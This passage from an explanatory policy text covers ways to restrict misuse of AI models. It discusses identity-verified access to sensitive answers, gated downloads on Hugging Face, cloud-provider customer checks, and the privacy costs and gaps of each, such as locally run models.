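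A LoRA for an image generator costs so little to make that people often replace a deleted one by training another. Deletion is still worthwhile because many people who would download a ready-made model of a classmate or colleague will not learn to train one, though it deters committed users much less.

### Checking who the user is

A provider that keeps its model weights private can make access to some answers depend on who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which parts of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but someone trying to evade vaccines could also use it, and a filter that checks only the question has to treat them the same way.

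Under Wybitul's proposal, the provider would sort sensitive answers into categories and refuse them by default. For moderate risks, users would show identification through an existing commercial service, at a one-time cost of under $2 each. For high risks, they would need something like a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries.

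That average is not spread evenly across users. If a service handled a billion queries a day, 0.85 per cent would be 8.5 million, and they would come disproportionately from biologists, doctors and students. Nobody has yet tested the whole system, and an identity check shows who is asking but not why. The check would still help with enforcement, because a banned user could not simply open another account and investigators would have a name to start with. A provider with verified users could also obey an order like the June 2026 letter to Anthropic without shutting off everyone.

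The main drawback is the risk to privacy. The provider, or whoever does its checks, would hold records linking people's real names to questions about diseases, weapons or security flaws, and thieves and some governments would want those records. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools that analyse usage without exposing individual conversations. It would also help if a separate company checked the documents and told the provider only whether the user qualified. Certificates are another problem, because some countries do not issue them and independent researchers may not qualify. Wybitul suggests approving such people by hand in the meantime, which is fair but slow.

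Gated downloads apply a similar check to files. On Hugging Face, a publisher can require people to share their contact details and can approve each request by hand. The publisher then knows who first received the file, but not who has it now. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online. A publisher could trace leaks by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, which would discourage careless sharing but would not recover a leaked file.

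Gating suits small, hazardous datasets with a few hundred legitimate users better than popular models with millions. It also means that a researcher who wants to show that a model is unsafe has to ask its developer for permission and reveal which institution is investigating. A neutral body could decide on these requests instead, with a deadline and a right of appeal.

Cloud companies can also check users, since they rent out the computers that large models need. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs. Its November 2026 rule on remote access already requires data centres to look into the ownership of some customers. Such checks can establish who is renting chips, how many and for how long, but reveal little about what they use them for. They would also make it harder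 for small foreign laboratories to rent computers that they cannot afford to buy.

Cloud checks don't cover models that people run at home. Gomes points to Ollama and LM Studio, programs that let people run compressed open models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor them. A model of K3's size is still too large for those computers, but the LoRA in the woman's case needed only one good graphics card. For files that small, a regulator has to rely on the hosting site when somebody uploads them, or on the police after somebody has used them.
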